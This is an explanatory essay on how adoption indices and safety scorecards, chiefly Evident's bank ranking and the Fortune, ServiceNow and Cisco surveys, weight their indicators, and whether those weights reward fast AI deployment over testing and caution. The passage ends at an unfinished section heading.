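# Do public rankings of corporate AI adoption reward speed over caution?

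## How an AI index turns company conduct into a score

An AI index is a published score or ranking that compares companies on what they do with artificial intelligence (AI). One kind, the adoption index, ranks adopters (banks, insurers, retailers and other companies that use AI in their business) on how much they use it or how prepared they are to use it. Publishers also call this "maturity" or "readiness". The other kind, the safety scorecard, grades developers, which build the models others use, on their safety practices or their openness. Developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Whether such rankings reward speed at the expense of caution depends largely on which facts about a company the publisher counts and how it adds them up.

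### Publishers and readers

Evident, a research company, has ranked banks on AI since January 2023. The October 2026 edition scores 50 of the world's largest banks on more than 70 indicators, which are individual measures such as the number of AI patents a bank holds (Evident, 2026). Evident applies the same approach to insurers, payments providers and asset managers, more than 100 institutions in all. It also sells benchmarking and research to financial firms, so the companies it ranks are also potential customers.

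The readers are mostly people in and around those firms. Evident reports over 15,000 newsletter subscribers across banking, technology, consulting, academia and government. Some ranked banks advertise their results. The Royal Bank of Canada issued a press release about its third place and its gains in two parts of the index (RBC, 2026). General news outlets cover the ranking as a business story, including Euronews in *UBS only European bank in AI adoption top 10* (2026).

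Safety scorecards have a different origin. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year, and the summer 2026 edition grades nine developers. The institute says competition may favour profit over safety, and it intends the public comparison to create reputational pressure for safety. Adopters are part of the audience here too. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades as a benchmark of how AI vendors govern themselves, but noted that a grade does not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

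Both publishers want companies to react, and it is reasonable to expect that they will. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) write in *Weights and importance in composite indicators* that rankings are popular partly because they push institutions to question their own standards. Evident favours metrics that are "responsive to direct action or investment", meaning that a bank can improve them by spending money or effort. This makes the index useful to managers, but it also means that companies can produce more of whatever the indicators count.

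### From conduct to a number

The standard guide to calculating such scores is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its examples are rankings of countries, but the methods apply to banks and AI developers with little change. The handbook sets out ten steps, from developing a theory of what is being measured to designing the charts, and a few of them determine a company's score.

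The publisher begins by choosing indicators. The OECD advises deciding what to measure before looking at which data exist, because a badly defined concept leads to bad measurement. It also advises separating inputs from outputs. An index of innovation performance should count new products but not research budgets, since a country can spend heavily and invent little. It is easy to confuse the two with AI as well. The number of AI specialists a bank employs is an input, while the number of its use cases (working applications, such as a system that screens payments for fraud) is an output. A reader can't tell from either count whether anyone tested the systems before they went live.

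Publishers then gather data, and their methods differ a good deal. Evident scores banks from company reports, public disclosures and third-party platforms, without access to internal records. For *Banking on trust*, Deloitte surveyed 135 senior leaders at large banks and scored AI governance on 41 indicators. The respondents know things that no outsider can, but they are describing their own institutions and face no penalty for flattering answers. The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded the developers on 37 indicators, mainly from public evidence, supplemented by a company survey.

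All of these methods leave gaps in the data. Statisticians worry most about gaps that depend on the missing value itself. In the OECD's example, households with high incomes are less willing to report their income. No statistical test can detect this pattern from the data alone. Company data probably suffer from it, since a firm with a good testing record has more reason to publish that record than a firm without one. Axios reported that four of the nine developers (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Three of those four received an F. Not answering may have lowered their grades, or weak practices may explain both the silence and the grades. An outside-in assessment can also miss good practice, because a bank that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing about it looks the same as a bank that does not test.

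The raw figures come in different units, so the publisher next puts them on a common scale. A popular method, known as min-max, gives the lowest company 0, the highest company 1 and everyone else a place in between:

x = (company's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose the weakest bank holds no AI patents and the strongest holds 400. A bank with 100 patents scores 0.25. If the leader then doubles its count to 800, that bank's score drops to 0.125, even though its own count hasn't changed. On a relative scale like this, standing still while others speed up lowers a score. Extreme values can also become unintended benchmarks, so the OECD recommends examining them first. The Future of Life Institute instead uses a fixed scale, the American grade-point system, in which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0, so one company's better grade doesn't lower another's.

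Finally the publisher assigns weights and adds up. A weight is the share of the total score that an indicator, or a group of indicators, can contribute. With n indicators the total is

S = w(1)·x(1) + w(2)·x(2) + … + w(n)·x(n)

where x(i) is the company's scaled score on indicator i, w(i) is the weight of that indicator, and the weights sum to 1. Publishers have many ways of arriving at weights. Some give a panel of experts 100 points each to spread over the indicators, and others derive the weights from the data. The OECD regards weights as value judgements whichever method produces them, and that includes equal weights. If a publisher weights ten indicators equally, and eight of them concern hiring and patents while two concern testing, then testing makes up 20% of the score, even if nobody ever decided that it should.

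In a weighted average, a high score in one part makes up for a low score in another, which is called compensation. The ratio of two parts' weights determines how many points in one make up for a point lost in the other.

Most published indices use a weighted average, which lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another. In an invented index with a weight of 0.8 on adoption and 0.2 on safety, Bank A scores 60 on adoption and 90 on safety, for a total of 66. Bank B scores 80 and 40, which gives it a total of 72 and a higher rank. Each adoption point is worth four safety points, so Bank B's 20-point lead on adoption outweighs its 50-point deficit on safety. Similarly, Capital One finished second overall in Evident's 2026 bank index because it came first on both talent and innovation, despite coming 40th out of 50 on leadership, which covers how the bank and its executives talk about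 AI. Other formulas, such as multiplying the parts together, limit this effect.

### What a weight does and does not tell

A part of an index affects the ranking only if companies score differently on it, whatever its weight. Becker and colleagues call it a misconception that a 20% weight on safety means safety decides a fifth of the ranking. Suppose every bank in the invented index scores 70 on safety, perhaps because all of them have published much the same principles. Each bank then receives 14 points for safety, and their order depends on adoption alone. Raising the safety weight to 50% would give each bank 35 points and leave the order unchanged.

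The general rule follows from the formula for how far total scores spread out, which Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, take as their starting point:

Var(S) = sum of w(i)²·Var(x(i)) + sum of w(i)·w(j)·Cov(x(i), x(j)) over all i ≠ j

Var is the variance, which measures how much companies differ on an indicator. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two indicators rise and fall together. If all companies score the same on indicator i, its variance and covariances are zero, and it drops out of the expression. If companies differ widely on it, or if it moves together with several other indicators, its influence can be much larger than its weight suggests.

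Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a university dean who gives publications, teaching and office work equal weight in a total score. If the variance of the publication scores is seven times that of each of the other two, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for about 78% of the variation in the total. Giving all three the same variance does not fully solve the problem. If teaching and office work are strongly correlated (0.7), each taken alone accounts for about 66% of the variation, and publications for only 23%.

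Real indices also show this gap between an indicator's weight and its influence on the total. In the Sustainable Society Index, which ranks countries, two parts each had a weight of two sevenths, but Paruolo and colleagues found that one explained 67% of the variance in the total and the other 9%. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but all four indicators had roughly equal influence. The publishers mostly could not have fixed this by choosing better weights. In four of the five indices where Paruolo and colleagues tried to match influence to stated importance, at least one weight would have had to be negative, so a better result on that indicator would have lowered the total. Beauducel and Kock offer an algebraic correction that does make the two match, but it adjusts for the correlations between indicators, which makes the score harder to explain to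 the people who receive it.

Evident's bank ranking shows a similar but milder mismatch. Leadership counts for 15% of the score, and transparency about responsible AI (the industry's name for policies, staff and research meant to keep a company's AI fair, lawful and safe) counts for 10%. Yet in the rankings Evident published in October 2026, banks' transparency ranks have a correlation of 0.82 with their overall ranks, compared with 0.61 for leadership. This doesn't establish that transparency drives the result. Banks with many AI staff may also publish a lot about responsible AI, so the more heavily weighted parts of the score could explain the correlation.

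A bank that wants to climb the ranking should still look at the stated weights, because one more point on a part adds exactly that part's weight to the total, however the other banks' scores are spread. It also needs to consider how many more points it can gain on each part and how much effort they would take. If it can gain 40 points on a part worth 10% by publishing a few documents, it would do better to work on that part than on one worth 15% where it already scores close to the maximum.

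### Speed, caution and the paperwork of caution

Speed here means deploying or announcing more AI sooner. The definition includes announcements because an assessment made from outside a company picks them up more easily than use. Caution means testing before deployment, releasing in stages, and delaying or withdrawing a system when the evidence calls for it. The two are not strict opposites. A company with a good testing team may launch early and safely, and one delayed by forty-year-old computer systems is slow without being cautious.

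An index can also look for caution in a company's principles, policies, committees and annual reports on responsible AI. A published policy is evidence of caution only if it can stop a launch. Suppose a bank has a published policy on fair lending, and its new credit model fails a bias check a week before launch. If the policy gives someone the authority to hold the launch, and that person uses it, the policy is evidence of caution. If the model goes live on schedule with a note in the file, the policy is little evidence of caution.

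There is some reason to think the distinction matters in practice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, found that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but that the infrastructure for responsible AI as a whole is not keeping pace with deployment. Axios described AI developers retreating from safety pledges even as capabilities grew. A pledge that a company can drop once it becomes inconvenient is weak evidence of what the company will do under pressure.

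Unfortunately, the paperwork is much easier to count. A policy has a web page, whereas a launch that a bank cancels after a bad test result usually leaves no public trace. The OECD warns that composite scores in general can lead to bad policy if they ignore aspects of performance that are hard to measure.

To understand what an index rewards, readers can ask what raises the score, what lowers it, and whether holding back can ever help. The names of the index's components are not enough to show what raises the score, since a component called "safety" may consist of page counts. Often, very little lowers the score. If every indicator counts something that a company has or does, a harmful deployment lowers the score only if some indicator records the harm.

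The third question comes down to arithmetic. A company that delays a launch gives up points wherever the index counts deployments, and may gain points wherever it counts testing or restraint. Its total rises only if

w(caution) × points gained > w(speed) × points lost

With invented weights of 0.8 for adoption and 0.2 for safety, a delay that lowers a company's adoption score by 5 points must raise its safety score by more than 20 to improve its overall score. If all the safety indicators count documents, the delay doesn't raise the safety score at all, however large the indicators' combined weight.

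## The Evident AI Index of banks

Evident's ranking of banks is a good test for these questions because the company publishes the weights of the index's four pillars and every bank's rank on each. Talent makes up 45% of the score, Innovation 30%, Leadership 15% and Transparency 10%. The index covers 50 banks from North America, Europe and parts of Asia-Pacific.

### What Evident counts

One half of Talent is capability, meaning the AI staff a bank already has, and the other is development, meaning how it recruits and trains them. Evident (2023) gave the fullest account of how it counted staff in its report on the first edition. Its researchers went through the LinkedIn profiles of 120,000 people at 23 banks who held any of 39 job titles, from data scientist to quantitative analyst. They recorded how many such people each bank had, how experienced they were and how long they had stayed. For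 development, they looked for apprenticeships, graduate jobs, training schemes and specialist recruiters, and used employees' reviews on Glassdoor to judge a bank's culture.

Evident also considers density, the share of all employees who work on AI. *Here's the 2025 Evident AI Index*, by Evident's founders Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025), puts this share at about one in fifteen for Capital One and one in forty for JPMorganChase. JPMorganChase had more AI staff in total, but Capital One ranked first on Talent. Capital One's AI team had grown by 73% in a year, in good part because the bank bought Discover, another card company. A merger can therefore raise a bank's Talent score even if neither company changes how it builds or tests its systems.

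Evident acknowledged from the start that relying on LinkedIn creates a bias. Fewer employees of French banks use the site, so a French bank may appear to have fewer AI staff than it does.

For Innovation, Evident counts research papers, patents, investments in AI companies and contributions to open-source software. Capital One had filed more than 1,700 AI patents by October 2025, the most of any bank in the index, and Citigroup had made the most investments in AI companies. Neither figure is a good measure of what customers or staff use, since a bank can patent a system and never launch it. According to Evident's *Talent depth and research focus reveal which banks are building scalable AI* (2026), some banks' research is moving out of public view, which may make published output a less complete signal, so a bank could lose Innovation points while doing more research than before.

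For the Leadership pillar, which is about publicity, Evident assesses how a bank describes its AI work in investor documents, press releases and other channels, and how much its chief executive and other senior managers talk about AI. It also looks at disclosed use cases and reported returns on investment, so deployment affects the score most directly through this pillar. In 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) climbed five places on Leadership, partly because it released new details about its applications, and JPMorganChase became the first bank to get full marks.

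Some of this publicity is now so common that it barely distinguishes one bank from another. Mousavizadeh and Ayles found that 48 of 50 banks had issued press releases about AI, and that the chief executives of 36 had given an interview focused on it. Financial results are scarcer, and Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) found only 16 banks that put a number on the value of AI across their entire corporate group. The Leadership pillar now includes a group of indicators called "Outcomes", whereas its 2023 description dealt mainly with how clearly a bank communicated.

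Under Transparency, Evident looks at responsible AI staff, research and communication. In the first edition it searched for published ethical principles, partnerships with other institutions, tools for explaining a model's decisions, descriptions of how a bank had adapted its risk management to AI, and jobs devoted to responsible AI. By 2025, 42 of the 50 banks had a senior person in charge of responsible AI, up from 33 a year earlier. UBS and Lloyds were among the banks that tied for first in one category because they had shared the most about their guardrails.

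Evident acknowledged in its 2023 report that it "cannot, and would not try to, assess" banks' many layers of risk management and governance from the outside. A high score on the Transparency pillar therefore shows that a bank talks openly about caution and employs people to work on it, but not whether those people have ever stopped a launch.

### The October 2026 results

JPMorganChase came first, as it has in all five editions, followed by Capital One and RBC. The table shows Evident's top ten and each bank's rank on the four pillars.

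| Bank | 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Talent | Innovation | Leadership | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Capital One | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 18 |
| RBC | 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| CommBank | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Wells Fargo | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| UBS | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| Bank of America | 7 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
| Citigroup | 8 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 42 | 19 |
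| Morgan Stanley | 9 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| TD Bank | 10 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 5 |

Citigroup and TD Bank entered the top ten, replacing HSBC and Goldman Sachs, which fell to 11th and 12th. Eight of the ten are now North American, one more than in 2025, and UBS is the only European bank left.

JPMorganChase and Capital One held first and second place from 2024 to 2026, but the gap between them changed. According to Banking Exchange's *JPMorganChase Named Leading Bank for AI Innovation*, the gap in their scores halved between 2024 and 2025. A year later, Euronews reported that JPMorganChase had widened its lead, and Crosman (2026), in *JPMorganChase still tops AI ranking as big-bank lead widens*, described a growing lead for big banks.

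Strength in hiring and patents can largely make up for saying little publicly about AI. Citigroup fell 16 places to 42nd on Leadership but still rose four places overall. Public communication alone isn't enough for a high overall rank. National Australia Bank ranks 7th on Leadership and CaixaBank 10th, but both are near the bottom on Innovation, CaixaBank is also 46th on Talent, and they rank 39th and 40th overall.

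Being open about responsible AI is also not enough to earn a bank a high overall rank. In 2025 four of the five British banks were in the top ten on Transparency, but none was in the top ten on Talent and only HSBC made the top ten overall. In 2026 Standard Chartered fell 15 places on Transparency but rose three overall because it gained on the other three pillars. Commerzbank climbed 17 places on Transparency but dropped six overall because it lost ground on the other three.

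Across all 50 banks, overall ranks correlate more strongly with Talent ranks (0.92) and Innovation ranks (0.87) than with Transparency or Leadership ranks. This is consistent with the weights, which make the index mainly a measure of AI staff and research.

### How the weights changed

In January 2023, Evident started with weights of 40% for Talent, 30% for Innovation, 15% for Leadership and 15% for Transparency. By October 2025, it had moved five percentage points from Transparency to Talent. The weights did not change between October 2025 and October 2026.

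Neither the 2025 newsletter nor the 2026 methodology gives a reason. There are two possible innocent explanations, though both are guesses. Transparency may have become less informative as more banks appointed responsible AI leaders and published principles. Or Evident may have come to see staff as the better guide to what a bank will do with AI, since Mousavizadeh and Ayles reported that banks with more AI staff roll out more use cases.

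Evident was rebuilding much of the index in those years anyway. The first edition covered 23 banks and used 143 indicators. The second covered 50 banks (JPMorganChase, 2023) and used over 100 indicators, according to National Technology News' *JP Morgan top bank in AI maturity index*. The index now uses a little over 70. Transparency's structure also changed. In 2023, one of its two halves was called "AI Controls" and covered the specific checks that a bank had made visible. Its current parts are responsible AI leadership, innovation and talent. Evident still gives credit for describing guardrails, as the results for UBS and Lloyds show, but controls no longer have their own heading.

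In 2023 a bank that lost one point on Talent could make up for it with 2.7 points on Transparency. It now needs 4.5.

Whether a shift of that size can alter the ranking depends on how close the banks are and where their strengths lie. Capital One and CommBank, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, make a good pair to test. In 2025 Capital One ranked 1st on Talent, 2nd on Innovation, 20th on Leadership and 17th on Transparency. CommBank ranked 4th, 13th, 4th and 2nd. Evident's ranking table gives ranks on the pillars and not scores, so the calculation needs a stand-in. Subtracting each rank from 51 gives 50 points for first place and 1 point for last. At the actual weights the totals are:

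Capital One: 0.45 × 50 + 0.30 × 49 + 0.15 × 31 + 0.10 × 34 = 45.25

CommBank: 0.45 × 47 + 0.30 × 38 + 0.15 × 47 + 0.10 × 49 = 44.50

Capital One is narrowly ahead, which matches its higher place in the published ranking. The next table repeats the sum with the January 2023 weights and with an invented set of weights that moves 15 points from Talent to Transparency.

| Weights (Talent / Innovation / Leadership / Transparency) | Capital One | CommBank |
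|---|---|---|
| 45 / 30 / 15 / 10 (2025 and 2026) | 45.25 | 44.50 |
| 40 / 30 / 15 / 15 (January 2023) | 44.45 | 44.60 |
| 30 / 30 / 15 / 25 (invented) | 42.85 | 44.80 |

CommBank overtakes Capital One once a little over four percentage points move from Talent to Transparency. Evident moved five in the opposite direction.

Ranks alone can't establish that the old weights would have put CommBank second, because they hide the distance between one bank's score and the next. The *AI & Banking Progress Report*, a news summary of the first edition, gives the top three scores as 62.6 for JPMorganChase, 41.4 for RBC and 39.0 for Citigroup. First and second place were 21.2 points apart and second and third were 2.4 points apart, but each gap counts as one rank.

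Using ranks in place of scores can put banks in the wrong order. On the 2026 ranks, this method gives Capital One 42.45 points and CommBank 45.40, but Evident placed Capital One second and CommBank fourth. Capital One's lead in Talent or Innovation, or both, must be much larger than its ranks suggest. With the real scores, reversing the two banks might take a far bigger change in the weights, though how much bigger is unknown. The example still shows that when one bank is strong on staff and another on openness, their order depends partly on the weights the publisher chooses.

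### The regional editions

Evident added two regional bank rankings in 2026, one for the Middle East and Africa and one for Latin America. A newspaper called the Middle East and Africa edition a "responsible AI index", although Talent made up 45% of the score there as well. The label would mislead readers who took a high rank as a sign of careful practice.

In the Latin American edition, Evident found that 16 of the 20 banks mentioned responsible AI commitments in strategic documents. Ten offered employees training in the subject, and nine had published formal principles. The counts fall as the commitments become more specific, and none of these commitments is evidence that a bank tested a particular system.

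### Does the index reward speed?

Evident wants banks to move quickly. In the 2023 report, Evident's founders hoped that managers, investors and suppliers would use the index "to accelerate corporate AI adoption", though they also wrote of helping companies to transform safely and of minimising harm. By 2025 the tone towards slower banks was sharper. Finance Connect quoted Mousavizadeh as warning that banks which fail to keep pace "risk losing the confidence of boards, regulators and investors". In that warning, he made little allowance for banks that are slow because their testing found a problem.

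Whatever Evident's aims, most of its formula has little to do with when a bank launches an AI tool. Suppose a bank licenses a chatbot from a developer and gives it to 100,000 employees within a month. The bank has hired almost nobody, written no papers and filed no patents, so it gains very little on the pillars that make up 75% of the score. It can gain on Leadership if it publicises the rollout and reports a return. Evident acknowledged in 2023 that banks that buy their technology might do worse on its count of AI developers than banks that build their own, and said that Innovation partly makes up for this by counting partnerships.

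BNP Paribas invested in the French developer Mistral in 2024, and later gave all 50,000 of its investment banking employees a platform with access to Mistral's models. Evident counts this kind of investment under Innovation. The rollout affected far more people, but it would most naturally count as a disclosed use case under Leadership, which has half the weight of Innovation.

A bank might instead hire 500 AI engineers and test everything they build for a year before releasing it. Its Talent score would rise as soon as the engineers updated their LinkedIn profiles. It would miss some credit for use cases and returns, but the whole Leadership category is worth only 15% of the index. In these two examples, the bank that builds slowly would score higher than the one that buys quickly.

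Counting staff may still be an indirect way of counting deployment. Mousavizadeh and Ayles found that the ten banks with the most AI staff rolled out, on average, nearly twice as many use cases as the rest. If a bank hires engineers to climb the ranking, it will probably want them to launch something. But these ten banks are likely to be large, and a large bank has more products, departments and places to use AI whether or not it moves quickly. The finding makes it plausible that the index indirectly favours speed, but it doesn't show that a bank of a given size deploys sooner because it has more AI staff.

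The case that the index rewards speed is somewhat stronger if speed includes announcing AI sooner, because banks get credit under Leadership for what they disclose. Evident's separate count of announcements reached 93 new use cases in the second quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, and Evident said banks were scaling AI faster than they could show evidence for it. But Capital One and Citigroup both made the top ten despite Leadership ranks in the forties, so a bank with enough engineers and patents does not need announcements to rank highly.

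#### The staff who check the models

The best evidence that Evident gives some credit for caution is in the Talent pillar, which counts staff who work in model risk. They validate a bank's models and challenge the teams that built them, and are the people most likely to delay a launch for a good reason. Evident now lists model risk under capability as one of three groups of staff, alongside AI development and implementation.

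It is hard to say how much caution counts in the index, since Evident's methodology gives no weights below pillar level. If Talent were split evenly between capability and development, and capability evenly among its three groups, model-risk staff would account for 7.5% of the total. Adding all of Transparency would raise the share connected with caution to 17.5%, a generous estimate because it counts every published principle as caution.

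The detailed Talent results of January 2023 suggest that model-risk staffing had little influence on the Talent rankings. JPMorganChase ranked 1st on Talent but 19th out of 23 on model-risk staff, while Santander ranked 18th on Talent and 3rd on model-risk staff. Only about 4% of the AI and data employees in Evident's sample worked in model risk, against 30% in AI development. Capability then covered six groups of staff, so model risk may count for more today.

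Even in assessing model-risk teams, Evident was partly interested in speed. It wrote in 2023 that strong teams help a bank deploy "safe AI models at a pace". That goal is reasonable, and a good validation team may well shorten the wait for approval. But Evident counts the people and their experience, and a team that managers routinely overrule can look the same on LinkedIn as one with the power to reject a model.

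#### Incidents and withdrawn systems

A bank's rank can fall because staff leave, rivals hire faster, or its chief executive stops giving interviews. None of the indicator groups in Evident's 2026 methodology refers to harm to customers, incidents, regulatory penalties, or failed or withdrawn systems. Evident does not name the 70 or so individual indicators there, so one of them could deduct points for these problems. However, every group description concerns something that a bank has, does or publishes.

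Evident's reliance on public information doesn't fully explain the omission. Deloitte reports that financial services now has more publicly reported AI incidents and hazards than any other industry, and that it recorded more incidents in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. An index based on public information could use such records, though they would need careful handling because large banks have more opportunities for things to go wrong and candid banks may report more of their incidents. Evident already counts LinkedIn profiles despite a similar data problem, the uneven use of LinkedIn in France.

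A bank that holds back loses a little in the Index and gains almost nothing. Suppose a bank finds that its new mortgage assistant gives worse answers to older customers, and withdraws it. Its Talent and Innovation scores don't change, because it still has its engineers and patents. It may lose credit under Leadership for the use case and any savings it had hoped to report. It might regain a little under Transparency by publishing a description of the controls that caught the fault. But a bank that published the same description and left the faulty assistant running could earn the same credit and keep the use case.

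## The Fortune AIQ list and vendors' surveys of AI maturity and readiness

Evident scores banks from public information, while Fortune magazine, the software company ServiceNow and the network-equipment maker Cisco base their adoption indices on surveys of executives. ServiceNow and Cisco sell products that companies buy when they adopt AI.

### How Fortune makes its list

The Fortune AIQ list ranks members of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, on how effectively they use AI. ServiceNow, whose software automates office work, sponsors the list. ServiceNow (2025) says that its Enterprise AI Maturity Index "served as the foundation for the methodology", but the link is loose because the scores come from a separate survey. Enterprise Technology Research (ETR), a market research firm, polled technology leaders at Fortune 500 companies in August and September 2025 and kept 165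 responses after quality checks.

Advisory Board's *Fortune's AIQ 50* describes the 2025 score as a weighted average of three parts. Respondents rated their own company's AI work and the return on it (self-report), rated other companies in their sector (peer-report), and named the one competitor they thought was using AI most effectively (peer-selection).

In 2026 Fortune expanded the list from 50 companies to 75 and added a part to the scoring for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For a company new to the list, the score is now a weighted average of the four parts. Fortune says the weights differ but does not publish them, so readers can't tell how much a company's self-assessment counts toward its score.

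For companies that were on the 2025 list, Fortune also counts last year's score, to keep the ranking steady. A good past score can therefore partly offset a bad year. For example, if last year's score had a weight of 20% (an invented figure), a company that scored 80 in 2025 and 60 on the new survey would get 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64, while a newcomer with the same survey score would get 60.

JPMorgan Chase rose from third to first in 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, slipped from first to second. Coca-Cola, Amazon, Nvidia, Mastercard and Visa came next. The top seven had all been in the previous top ten. Carrier, which makes air conditioning, and the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs were unranked in 2025 and took eighth and ninth place, while Microsoft rose from 14th to tenth. JPMorgan Chase also leads Evident's bank index, which uses quite different data. This is some evidence that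 the bank really is ahead, though the people who rated it for Fortune may have read about Evident's ranking.

The results depend on few people. ETR's 2026 poll had 167 respondents across 18 sectors, or about nine per sector. If three out of nine name the same competitor, it has a third of the votes, but the standard error would be about 16 percentage points even with random sampling (the square root of 0.33 × 0.67 / 9). ETR adds data from its other surveys of the past year, which helps with questions it has asked before. Companies in different sectors are also hard to compare, because respondents rate only companies in their own sector. Cleveland-Cliffs finished one place above Microsoft, but it competed for votes with other materials companies.

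Fortune lists governance as a topic only for the peer ratings. The self-report questions cover implementation, return on investment, spending and value. Respondents could describe their own company's governance, but Fortune mentions no question about it. Instead, they judge their rivals' governance, which they mostly can't see.

### What ServiceNow counts as maturity

Governance has a larger and clearer place in ServiceNow's index. For the *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2025* (Kotu, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), ServiceNow and the consultancy Oxford Economics surveyed 4,473 directors and executives in 16 countries on five equally weighted dimensions: strategy and leadership, workflow integration, talent, AI governance, and realising value from AI investment. Governance therefore makes up 20% of the score.

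Within each dimension, the researchers combined the answers by principal component analysis. In its simplest form, this technique looks for the weighted sum

a(1)·z(1) + a(2)·z(2) + … + a(k)·z(k)

that varies most from company to company, where the z's are the answers, the a's are their weights, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Answers that rise and fall together usually get large weights. Kotu and colleagues present this as an objective way to find the most important patterns, but the most important pattern in the data need not be the most important fact about a company. If a survey asked whether a company had ever stopped a launch, and the answers had little to do with the answers about policies and committees, the technique would probably give that question a small weight.

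The published governance questions cover some precautions. In 2025, 72% of "Pacesetters" (the highest-scoring 18% of organisations) had made significant progress in assessing potential AI applications and their data requirements, compared with 48% of the rest. For writing AI-specific policies and dealing with data security, the figures were 63% and 42%.

ServiceNow rebuilt the index in 2026. *New research* (Struble, 2026) lists seven pillars: vision and leadership, management and culture, data modernisation, governance, talent and skills, AI-enabled workflows, and value creation. If the weights are still equal, governance now counts for a seventh of the score, down from a fifth. The new edition draws on responses from 4,500 executives in 19 countries and 2,000 employees.

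The average score fell from 44 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, then rose to 51 in 2026. ServiceNow attributes the fall to technology outpacing companies' ability to use it, and the rise to companies finding clearer direction. Changes to the pillars and the countries surveyed are at least as plausible an explanation for the rise. Other surveys found no comparable increase. In *Ambition Is Everywhere, Maturity Is Rare* (2026), a survey of 1,900 organisations by the market research firm IDC, the average was 2.43 on a five-stage scale, up from 2.39 a year earlier.

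The Pacesetters of 2026 are the 21% of organisations that scored above 60. They averaged 74, compared with 45 for the rest. ServiceNow publishes many comparisons between the two groups, which need careful reading. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Inside ServiceNow's AIQ data, the widest gap between AI leaders and laggards*, reports that 57% of Pacesetters invest in continuing AI training, against 4% of others. But talent is one of the pillars that determine who is a Pacesetter, so a wide gap on training is partly built into the definition. The same problem affects the finding that Pacesetters take governance more seriously.

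Diana David, ServiceNow's director of futures, told a Fortune conference that only 9% of organisations run multi-step autonomous workflows in which people do not check every step. The share is 36% among Pacesetters and 2% among the others. Since AI-enabled workflows are a pillar of the index, removing human checks probably raises a company's score.

Dropping the checks is not necessarily reckless. A clerk who approves 300 routine steps a day may catch less than one who reviews only the five risky ones, and Struble writes that the leading organisations decided early where human judgement begins. David also called "AI adoption for everyone" her pet peeve, because companies hand out tools without training and mistake this for maturity. Still, some of the 36% could have dropped the checks after months of testing, and others to save money.

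### Cisco's readiness index

Cisco has run its AI Readiness Index since 2023. The third edition (Cisco, 2025) is based on a survey of about 8,000 senior leaders responsible for AI at organisations with more than 500 employees, in 30 markets and 26 industries. Cisco's *AI Readiness Index Methodology* describes the survey as double-blind, meaning that respondents did not know Cisco had commissioned it and Cisco does not know who they were.

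The index has 49 indicators. An organisation scores 100% on an indicator for full deployment, 25% to 50% for partial deployment and 0% for no deployment. Cisco groups the indicators into six pillars and combines the pillar scores into a total out of 100. Organisations with 86 or more are Pacesetters, which is also ServiceNow's name for its top class. Below them are Chasers, Followers and, at 30 or below, Laggards. In each of the three editions, about 13% of organisations have been Pacesetters.

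Cisco says it weights the pillars by importance, but its current methodology doesn't give the weights. Cisco (2023) published them for the first edition. MSP Channel's *Cisco's 2024 AI Readiness Index* describes the same six pillars and 49 measures a year later, so the old weights may still apply. The table shows the 2023 weights and the lowest score a Pacesetter could have on each pillar with full marks on the other five.

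| Pillar | Weight in 2023 | Lowest possible score for a Pacesetter |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 25% | 44 |
| Data | 20% | 30 |
| Strategy | 15% | 7 |
| Governance | 15% | 7 |
| Talent | 15% | 7 |
| Culture | 10% | 0 |

An organisation could thus be "fully prepared" with a governance score of 7 out of 100, but not with an infrastructure score of 40. Few real companies are likely to have such uneven scores. The infrastructure chapter of the 2023 report also covers security, including whether a company can detect attacks on its AI models, so some caution counts towards the infrastructure score too. In 2025, 75% of Pacesetters said they were fully equipped to control and secure AI agents, compared with 31% of all organisations.

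Cisco also asks about time pressure. In 2023, 97% of respondents said the urgency to deploy AI had increased in their company within six months, most often because of the chief executive and senior managers. 61% thought they had a year at most to carry out their AI strategy before falling behind significantly damaged the business. The share of Pacesetters has hardly moved since then, so most companies must have passed that deadline without becoming fully prepared. In 2025 Cisco asked instead about the urgency to show a return on AI, and 82% felt more of it, according to *Realizing the Value of AI* (2025).

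#### Pressure without names

Cisco names no companies, so none can lose a customer or a job applicant over a published rank. Its benchmark can only influence companies through comparison with unnamed rivals. Cisco offers an online assessment that lets a company place itself in one of the four classes. A board member who has seen the report can ask management which class the company belongs to, and a chief executive would not want to answer "Laggard."

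The accompanying advice leans towards speed. Cisco tells readers to "follow the Pacesetters" and warns that slow rollouts can stall progress and value. Its *How CEOs see AI in 2026* presents the Pacesetters as an example of how to act on chief executives' priorities, the first of which is upgrading infrastructure. Cisco also recommends guardrails, monitoring and security.

*CEOs want to ramp up their AI spending as FOMO kicks on* (Davison, 2026) reports another Cisco survey, in which 67% of chief executives worried that they were underinvesting in AI, up from 57% a year earlier. The survey doesn't connect this worry to the readiness index, and it could also come from reading the news and talking to competitors. The index may do little more than quantify a fear that executives already had.

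### How far to trust the answers

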